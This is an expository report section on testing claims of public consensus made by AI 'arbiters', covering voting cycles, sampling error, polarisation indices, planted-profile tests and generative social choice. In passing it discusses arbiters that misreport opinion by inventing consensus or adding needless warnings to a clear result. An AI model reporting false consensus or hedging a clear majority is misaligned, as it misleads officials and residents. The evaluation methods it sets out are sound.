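Officials who get accurate information sometimes act on it. In 2008 New Mexico's governor called a special session of the legislature to consider several spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the legislators. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

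The random choice makes this good evidence that the information changed votes, but the experiment covered a single state legislature. Alexander Coppock argued in 2014 that the total effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators who received results also influenced colleagues who did not, but he withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2017) after other researchers found a coding error. In the corrected analysis, the plausible ranges for the influence on colleagues and for the direct effect both include zero. The correction doesn't overturn the original comparison, which used a different method, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the exact size of the effect.

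*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports a larger pair of experiments with much less encouraging results. The experiments invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no more accurate about those opinions than they had been before, or than other legislators were.

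The two results may differ because of what the researchers sent and when. The New Mexico legislators received a few figures about proposals they were about to vote on, while the others had to visit a dashboard that covered policies in general. If this explanation is right, a one-line claim in a briefing could influence officials more than the full data behind it. It would also be hard to correct a false report just by publishing the responses, since officials might not read them.

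Politicians also adjust what they say to match what they hear about voters. Dur, Non and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, surveyed 2,114 Dutch voters and found that most liked testing policies in randomised trials. They then surveyed 126 politicians, telling half of them this result before asking their own opinions. Politicians who learned that voters were keener than they had thought expressed more support for trials than similar politicians who had not yet heard the result. Those who had already judged voters correctly did not change their answers.

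A false report would instead put pressure to change on the politicians who had judged the public correctly, because it would contradict them. Dur and colleagues tested only true information, and it had no statistically significant effect on whether politicians said they would actively back more trials. Only about a fifth of the politicians they invited completed the survey, and left-wing parties were over-represented. Because the study recorded what this sample of politicians said, it is weaker evidence of what politicians in general do.

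### Why a win does not show support for a policy

Leaders have long read too much into election results. As the first section explained, an election does not show why voters chose the winner. Dahl adds that presidents who claim a mandate also conclude that their policies should prevail when Congress disagrees. If voters chose the winner for other reasons, that conclusion fails too.

In 1984, Ronald Reagan won the presidency in a landslide, but on the same day Democratic candidates won 52% of the national vote for the House of Representatives. Anyone who read a policy mandate into both results would have to conclude that voters had endorsed opposing policies.

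Surveys can supply the missing information by asking voters for their reasons, as the political scientist Stanley Kelley argued. Dahl accepts this but points out that the analysis arrives too late. Winners announce their mandates within days, whereas *The American Voter*, based mainly on interviews from 1952 and 1956, did not appear until 1960. An AI arbiter with everyone's rankings doesn't have to wait, because it can count the pairwise majorities before it writes its report. But rankings, like votes, do not record people's reasons. A resident may have put the park first only to keep flats off the site, and a council that takes this as a wish for playgrounds has made the same mistake as the president.

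Reagan's presidency also shows the danger of expecting a decision to last. Nearly eight years after the 1980 election, Dahl observed that the main policies for which Reagan's supporters had claimed a mandate had persistently failed to win majority support, and that the major domestic programmes they opposed were still in place. However, Dahl regards the mandate mainly as a tool of persuasion. Presidents who claim one may know how weak it is, so these cases are better evidence that the claims were unfounded than that anyone was deceived.

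### From polls and elections to AI reports

All of this research on officials concerns elections, contact from constituents, or surveys that people carried out and reported. It applies to AI arbiters only if officials read an arbiter's report and believe it. Officials seem likely to read a report that their department commissioned, since the department presumably wants the answer and a summary takes less effort to read than a dashboard.

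It is harder to predict whether officials would believe an AI summary. The New Mexico figures came from a survey of more than 10,000 people, and a professor signed the invitation to the Dutch politicians. Officials might trust an AI summary less than either source, but they may not know that they are reading one. In the Canadian consultation, officials wrote the final text from the AI pipeline's output, so a minister could read its claims as ordinary government prose.

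The effect of a false consensus also depends on what else officials know. A national politician can compare a report with published polls, while a town council deciding on a cycle lane probably has none. If the AI report is the council's only account of local opinion, a false consensus is more likely to sway a council that wants to follow the public than one that doesn't care. The responsiveness that Butler and Nickerson found would then move decisions away from what residents want.

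### The case for a clear answer

Reporting division also has drawbacks, because a council that puts off a decision is still choosing an outcome. If the council deciding on the cycle lane reads that the town is split and does nothing, the 48 residents who want to scrap the plan get their way over the 52 who want to build it.

A clear account of public opinion can also help people act together. Someone who wrongly believes that few others share a view may see no point in speaking up. Enríquez and colleagues report that, in a study by Braley and colleagues (2025), showing people accurate displays of how opinions were distributed increased both agreement across party lines and willingness to take collective action. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland all worked on that study, so their account is not independent, but other research is consistent with it. *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces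 American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023) found that state legislators vastly overestimated how far the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices. As the title indicates, correcting this belief reduced the legislators' own support for them.

These results support accurate reports of agreement, including agreement that people had not noticed, but not invented ones. A false report might produce as much cooperation as a true one for a while, because people cooperate when they expect others to. Residents who read that everyone wants the park might turn up to plant trees. But the 60 who prefer the clinic know their own opinions, and once they talk to each other, they have a reason to distrust the next report as well.

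The council can get most of the benefit without falsely claiming consensus. To act together, residents need to know what the council will build, when, and why, but they don't need to believe that all their neighbours wanted it. Enríquez and colleagues also cite research in which citizens were more willing to accept even unfavourable outcomes when they thought the process had been fair and inclusive. The 48 opponents of the cycle lane might accept losing by four votes, but they are less likely to think the process was fair if the council announces that they agreed.

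## How to test a claim of consensus

If a council has the residents' own answers or can collect them, it can check a report of consensus before acting on it, mostly by counting those answers. Testing the arbiter that wrote the report requires more data, because the tester needs many populations whose preferences are already known.

### Checking one report

The check has seven steps:

1. List every claim about what people want, and label it as a claim of majority, consensus, accepted compromise or mandate. Note whom it describes, since "residents" covers more people than "those who replied".
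2. Collect each person's ranking of the options, and ask separately which options they could not live with.
3. For every pair of options, count how many people prefer each one.
4. Look for a Condorcet winner, and then for cycles among the other options.
5. If only a sample answered, work out whether each majority is larger than sampling error.
6. Recount the rankings under other voting rules and see whether the winner changes.
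7. Divide people into camps and count how many in each camp accept the option.

Some claims need more than one label. Readers could take "Residents back a trial of the cycle lane" to mean that most people prefer the trial or that nearly everyone could accept it, so the council should test both meanings.

Getting every participant to judge every option is easy with three options but hard with 200. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that on platforms such as Polis each participant evaluates only a small fraction of the statements. A missing answer in such data does not indicate disapproval. It also helps to ask some people the same comparison twice, as *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022) did with policy proposals in France and Brazil. If many people reverse their answers, a second survey may not find the same narrow majority.

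Testers should keep looking for cycles even after finding a Condorcet winner, because the two can coexist, as *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) points out. Suppose the council with the empty site adds a fourth use, a park with a small clinic, and most residents prefer it to each of the original three. The council could then truthfully report a majority for the combined plan, but it could not say what residents want if that plan falls through, because the original three uses still form a cycle.

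The table applies the counting steps to the two reports from the first section.

| Check | "Residents favour the park" | "Residents back a trial" |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head results | Park beats housing 65 to 35 but loses to the clinic 40 to 60 | Trial beats scrapping 52 to 48 but loses to building 48 to 52 |
| Condorcet winner | None | Building |
| Winner under other rules | Housing under Borda, park under the other three | Building under all four |
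| Majority claim | False | False |

If the winner changes when a different voting rule is applied to the same rankings, there may be no consensus. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head-to-head, in 86% of the elections it gathered, and every voting rule it examined picked that winner at least 88% of the time. But among rankings of cities, only 37% had a Condorcet winner. Another 28% had an option that lost to none of the others but tied with at least one, which an arbiter should report as a tie.

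The compromise claim needs approvals. Suppose the council with the cycle lane asks its 100 residents what they could live with, and gets these invented answers:

| Option | Accepted by the 52 who want the lane | Accepted by the 48 who want to scrap it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the lane | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| One-year trial | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| Scrap the plan | 4 | 48 | 52 |

More than half the town accepts each of the three options, including the two that are direct opposites, so the totals are weak evidence of a compromise. Only a quarter of the opponents could live with the trial, so the claim that "residents can accept a trial" is false.

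In the empty-site example, suppose instead that 93 of the 100 residents could live with housing, including 20 of the 25 who rank it last. It would then be accurate to describe housing as an accepted compromise, even though a majority still prefers the park.

A mandate claim needs questions about the policy itself and, ideally, a second survey some weeks later to see whether the wish is stable.

### When only a sample answers

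The 100 residents in each example have so far been the whole population, and a full count has no sampling error. If they are a random sample from a larger town, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n respondents is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Result | Respondents | Margin | Plausible range for the larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 100 | 10 points | 50% to 70% |
| 60 to 40 | 1,000 | 3 points | 57% to 63% |
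| 52 to 48 | 400 | 5 points | 47% to 57% |

The clinic's win over the park is the least certain result in the cycle. After allowing for the margin of error, it is only just above one half with 100 respondents, but secure with 1,000. A lead of 52 to 48 among 400 people does not establish a majority. The council would need about 2,400 respondents for the whole range to stay above 50%. People often mistakenly compare the gap between the two sides with the margin of error for one side's share. Here the gap is 4 points and its own margin is 10, because every person who changes sides moves the gap by two people.

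*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proves that the number of answers needed to tell a population just above an even split from one just below it grows with one over the square of the lead. Halving the lead therefore roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, however an algorithm chooses whom to ask.

The margin-of-error formula also assumes a random sample, so it does not apply to a consultation that anyone may answer. A department that received 11,000 voluntary replies cannot claim, on the basis of that number, to have measured public opinion precisely.

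### How sure one can be of a cycle

Three options form a cycle only if all three majorities are real. If each majority passes its own test, the council needs no extra correction for having tested three, but it does need one if it searched many sets of options for a cycle. Ten options contain 120 sets of three, and when several contests are close to even, some sets may form a cycle in a sample by chance. One safeguard is to count only cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by a chosen amount, as Dong and colleagues do. The empty site passes if that amount is 5 points and fails if it is 15.

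*Optimal Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Social Choice* (2020) develops tests of whether an option is the winner but leaves open the best test for pairwise comparisons. Resampling is a practical alternative, and it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 rankings at random from the 100 collected, putting each one back after drawing it. Some residents will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Count the pairwise majorities again, and record whether they form a cycle.
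3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and report the share of draws with a cycle.

For the empty site, the cycle appears in about 97% of draws. In most of the other draws, the park ties with the clinic or beats it. If 20 residents had answered, split 8, 7 and 5 in the same three ways, the cycle would appear in only about 62% of draws. The council could then report a cycle in the sample, but could not conclude that the whole town has one.

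The computer must draw whole rankings, because drawing the three comparisons separately would lose the connection between each person's answers. That connection determines how likely the majorities are to change together. If the council searched many options for a cycle, it should repeat the whole search in every draw.

The 97% describes how well the finding holds up when different people happen to answer, not the probability that the town has a cycle. A few unusual draws also don't mean much. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) resampled each election in its data 1,000 times, for 416,000 draws in all, to look for a different voting paradox, and warned that so many draws will include some rare events.

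### Measures of division

A single number for how divided people are would save a reader some work, but each of the available numbers leaves something out.

The simplest measure of agreement is the average size of the pairwise margins, which *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) calls the agreement index. The margin for a pair of options is the difference between the shares of people who prefer each one. The margins for the empty site are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so its index is 0.33. All three margins for the cycle lane are 0.04, so its index is 0.04. The town with no majority choice therefore scores far higher than the town that has one. The index can't detect a cycle because it ignores which option wins each pair.

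It also gives zero both to a town split evenly into two opposed camps and to one where every possible ranking is equally common. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore designed a polarisation index to separate these cases. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in a different order. Let κ₁ be the smallest possible total distance from all voters to a single ranking, and κ₂ the smallest total when each voter counts towards the nearer of two rankings. With n voters and m pairs of options,

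P = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (n × m)

In the town with the cycle lane, the best single ranking is the majority's. Each of the 48 opponents disagrees with it on all three pairs, so κ₁ is 144. Two rankings together match everyone's views exactly, so κ₂ is 0 and P is 0.96. For the empty site, κ₁ is 120, κ₂ is 50 and P is 0.47. The town's high score clearly reflects its deep split. But the site's middling score doesn't show that majority preferences form a cycle, and neither score shows whether people could accept the same option.

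Approval votes can make a divided group appear to agree. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) tests an index that treats an option as agreed if nearly everyone approves of it or nearly everyone disapproves. When each of 60 voters approved only one option, and no two approved the same one, the index was 0.97 out of 1 because the voters agreed in rejecting almost everything. An arbiter that reported this as 97% agreement would be badly wrong. Another index in the same study gives these voters a score of zero.

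Support in the least favourable camp is the best of these measures for testing a claim of compromise. In the invented approval figures above, it is 80% for housing on the empty site and 25% for the cycle lane trial. Like Polis's score, it depends on how somebody divides people into camps.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* avoids fixed camps by giving every possible group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the alternatives to it. The 48 opponents of the cycle lane can block building it because they prefer two of the three options (67%) to building, which is above their 52% threshold. An option's "critical epsilon" is how much the rule must be relaxed before no group can block that option, and lower is better. It is about 0.15 for building, 0.19 for scrapping and 0 for the trial.

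The measure uses only rankings, so the trial scores well for being in the middle of every ranking, even though only a quarter of the opponents could live with it. The score also depends on which alternatives are on the list.

In tests with simulated voters, the Schulze method picked statements whose critical epsilon was about ten times that of the statements picked by a veto-based rule. Plurality did worse than choosing a statement at random.

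### When there are only comments

Many consultations collect only comments. A council can still have people read them and record each writer's position on each option, with "unclear" as a permitted answer. If 45 of 100 comments support a cycle lane, 30 oppose it and 25 are unclear, support among the writers is between 45% and 70%, which doesn't establish a majority. The simplest remedy is often to write back to the 25 and ask for their position.

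Software that compares texts is a poor substitute for a reader. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether the similarity between two embeddings reveals what people prefer. They used 11 datasets from online deliberations, with 1,462 participants. The software had to identify which of two statements a person had rated higher, using only each statement's similarity to that person's own text. Four widely used models were right 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

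Even this modest success arose largely because people who agree tend to use similar words. The researchers wrote 875 harder cases in which one statement kept a participant's words but reversed the position, while another kept the position in different words. Accuracy fell to 48% for the best model and 6% for the worst. Mahajan's coverage score relies on the same kind of similarity, so the same caution applies.

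Special training raised the best model's accuracy to 69% on the real data. Learning from participants' votes on the same topic raised it to 78%, so votes helped more than better software. About 22% of the comparisons were still wrong. If a classifier misread both sides at that rate, a town that split 90 to 10 would appear to split 72 to 28. Such errors would hide agreement, but errors that favoured one side could produce a majority that doesn't exist. Blair and colleagues advise against using embeddings as a basis for binding decisions.

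### Testing an arbiter with planted profiles

Checking one report shows whether that report is true. To learn how often an arbiter gets such reports wrong, a tester can give it many planted profiles and compare its answers with the correct ones. A basic set needs four kinds:

| Kind of profile | Example with 100 residents | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Clear majority | 90 rank the park first, 10 rank it second, and 98 accept it | Agreement on the park |
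| Narrow majority | 52 want the lane, 48 want to scrap the plan | A majority for building, but no agreement |
| Cycle | The empty site | No majority choice |
| Two equal camps | 50 want the lane, 50 want to scrap the plan | An even split |

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* sets a partial precedent by scoring models against an oracle, a procedure that supplies the correct answer. Here, a short program that counts the majorities can serve as the oracle. The tester should vary the numbers and subjects, since a model may have been trained on the textbook three-voter cycle.

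The false-consensus rate comes from test populations whose majority preferences form a cycle or whose members split into equal camps, because any report of a majority choice or an agreement is false there. The missed-consensus rate comes from populations with a clear majority. Populations with a narrow majority need a separate score, because a majority claim is true there and including them in either rate would penalise accurate reports.

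The results for three arbiters might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Arbiter | False reports on 200 divided populations | False-consensus rate | Missed agreements on 200 populations in agreement | Missed-consensus rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "divided" | 0 | 0% | 200 | 100% |
| Always names a popular choice | 200 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Counts before answering | 12 | 6% | 10 | 5% |

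A buyer who saw only the false-consensus rate would choose the arbiter that always answers "divided".

Even if both of an arbiter's error rates are low, many of its consensus reports can be false when most of the populations it serves are divided. Suppose the third arbiter serves 1,000 councils, 900 of them with divided residents. It will report consensus falsely for 54 of the 900 and correctly for 95 of the other 100, so more than a third of its consensus reports will be false.

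Small tests can also make an arbiter look more accurate than it is. If it makes no errors on 100 independent profiles, its true error rate could still be about 3%. Asking about one profile in 100 different ways does not count as testing 100 profiles.

Variations of each profile have another purpose, which is to find out what triggers a false report. The tester should change:

- the order and names of the options, in case the model favours whatever comes first or simply likes parks;
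- the wording of the question, from "What do residents want?" to "Do residents agree, and if so, on what?";
- the user's request, with and without a demand for one clear answer;
- the form of the data, from a table of rankings to written comments.

Three options can be listed in six orders. Combined with four profiles, two wordings, two kinds of request and two forms of data, these make 192 prompts, and the tester should run each one several times. The demand for one answer deserves particular attention because the models in Du's study usually named a single option unless users asked to decide the trade-off themselves. If false reports appear only when the prompt demands one answer, a council can avoid many of them by changing its question.

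Before using written comments, the tester should have people confirm that the comments convey the planted preferences. Otherwise an arbiter may lose marks because a comment was badly written. Two people who don't know which profile produced a report should score it by labeling its claims independently, distinguishing "I recommend the park" from "residents want the park". DeliberationBank's ratings of how well a summary represents individuals could supplement this score but not replace it.

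### What an accurate report would say

An accurate report can be as short as one sentence, such as this one for the empty site: "Whichever use the council picks, at least 60 of 100 residents would prefer another." It can also include the three majorities for readers who want the details.

| Population | Accurate report | Recommendation without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The empty site, with the invented approvals | "No use beats both others head to head, but 93 of 100 residents could live with housing." | "I recommend housing because so few people reject it. A majority would still rather have the park." |
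| The cycle lane, with the invented approvals | "52 of 100 residents want the lane and 48 want to scrap it. Only 12 of those 48 could live with a trial." | "I recommend building the lane because more people want it, and discussing parking with its opponents first." |
| A random sample of 400 that splits 52 to 48 | "The survey is too close to show which side is larger in the town." | "I recommend the lane on safety grounds. The survey does not settle the question." |
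| 90 of 100 rank the park first and 98 accept it | "Residents agree on the park: 90 rank it first and 98 accept it." | "I recommend the park, which nearly everyone accepts." |

The last row matters as much as the others, because an arbiter that adds warnings about diverse perspectives to a 90 to 10 result also misreports the town's opinion.

### Reporting several statements

A single statement has to merge the camps or leave one out. Generative social choice avoids this by producing a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method that works roughly as follows for 100 people and five statements:

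1. People write their opinions and rate a few example statements.
2. A language model writes candidate statements for groups of like-minded people.
3. The model predicts how each person would rate every candidate.
4. The system adds the candidate that its 20 strongest supporters like best, judged by the lowest rating among those 20. It then sets those 20 people aside.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the remaining people until the slate is full.

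The method guarantees a property called balanced justified representation. The system matches each statement on the slate to an equal share of the people. If 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement at least 5 out of 6, then at least one of them must be matched to a statement they also rate 5 or higher. This holds for any statement that anyone could write, not only those the system drafted.

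The proof assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In practice, GPT-4o put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. It received much more information than the embedding models, including each person's ratings of four other statements.

Fish and colleagues ran a pilot on abortion policy in August 2024 for a later version of the study. They built a slate of five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents, and 100 other people rated it. They then matched each rater to one statement, in equal groups of 20, and 84 of the raters felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. A slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step, without the method, reached 78 with the same raters.

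The gap of six people is small, and both slates benefited from the matching, which the researchers chose to make the ratings as high as possible. The 84 people did not agree with one another. Three of the statements were clearly for abortion rights, one was clearly against, and one combined discomfort about abortion with support for legal access in cases of hardship. "84% felt well represented" is a good result for a description of disagreement, but a newspaper that reported it as 84% support for a policy would be reporting a false consensus.

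Slates can misrepresent how many people hold each view. In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give the example of nine people who hold one view and one who holds the opposite. A slate with two equally long statements, one for each view, makes the views look equally common. Their version of the guarantee divides the total length in proportion to how many people hold each view, so the majority's statements would get nine tenths of the words.

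Choosing statements in proportion to their support can leave out small groups. If five statements represent 100 people, only groups of 20 or more are entitled to one. If 88 residents wanted the cycle lane and 12 opposed it, all five statements could support the lane, and a reader might conclude that nobody objected. Printing the number of people behind each statement, and the number whom no statement fits, would prevent this mistake.

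Model errors weaken the guarantee further. Boehmer and colleagues prove that if the model's statements attract at least a fraction γ of the best possible support, and its predictions of ratings are exact, the guarantee still holds for groups 1/γ times as large. If γ is 80%, a group would need 25 members instead of 20. They also allow for errors in the predicted ratings, which weaken the guarantee more. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) states that this approach can produce representative slates but does not scale well enough to build a new slate for each user's question.

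A council can audit a slate wherever it came from. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed for the lists of questions that citizens' assemblies put to experts. When people simply approve or don't approve each statement, the council looks for the largest group whose members all approve of one missing statement and of nothing on the slate. It then divides the group's size by the number of people who deserve one place. A score below 1 means that no group large enough to deserve a place has been left out in this way. If all five statements on a slate support the cycle lane, the 48 opponents form such a group, and their score is 48 / 20, or 2.4.

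When De and colleagues applied the method to past deliberations, lists of questions that an algorithm selected or a language model wrote were generally more representative than the moderators' choices. But the researchers had no votes on the questions, so they inferred support from the similarity of embeddings. They validated this by checking that they could use the embeddings to identify duplicate questions, which is easier than identifying what somebody supports. If a council has real approvals, those are a better measure of support than embeddings.

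### Learned consensus regions

*Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) looks for a range of opinions that people broadly accept. It places all opinions on one line, for instance from rapid development of AI to a permanent ban, and assumes that each person approves of one unbroken stretch of it. Each point's score is the number of people who approve of it minus the number who don't. The algorithm samples statements and returns the stretch with the highest total score. Positions count for more if people raise them often, so agreement on something nobody disputes has less influence.

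With enough sampled statements, the region will probably score close to the best one possible. For 100 voters and the precision used in the experiments, the formula for this guarantee gives more than 100 billion statements. In simulations, fewer than 140,000 were usually enough, and the system chose its questions well enough that it needed to ask each voter about only 30 or so of them.

Those simulations used artificial voters whose preferences fitted the assumption of a single line. The cycle lane might fit it too, with the trial between building and scrapping. The empty site does not, because its residents' preferences form a cycle, and Duncan Black showed that preferences that fit a line can't do that. Software that forced the residents onto a line would remove the cycle before anyone looked for it.

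The guarantee also does not ensure that most people approve of the best region. Suppose 40 of 100 residents approve only of building the lane, 40 only of scrapping the plan and 20 only of the trial. Disapproval exceeds approval everywhere, but the algorithm still returns the point with the least bad score, which is either building or scrapping. 60 residents reject each of those. Before calling the result a consensus region, an arbiter would have to check its approval rate and be able to report that there is no consensus.
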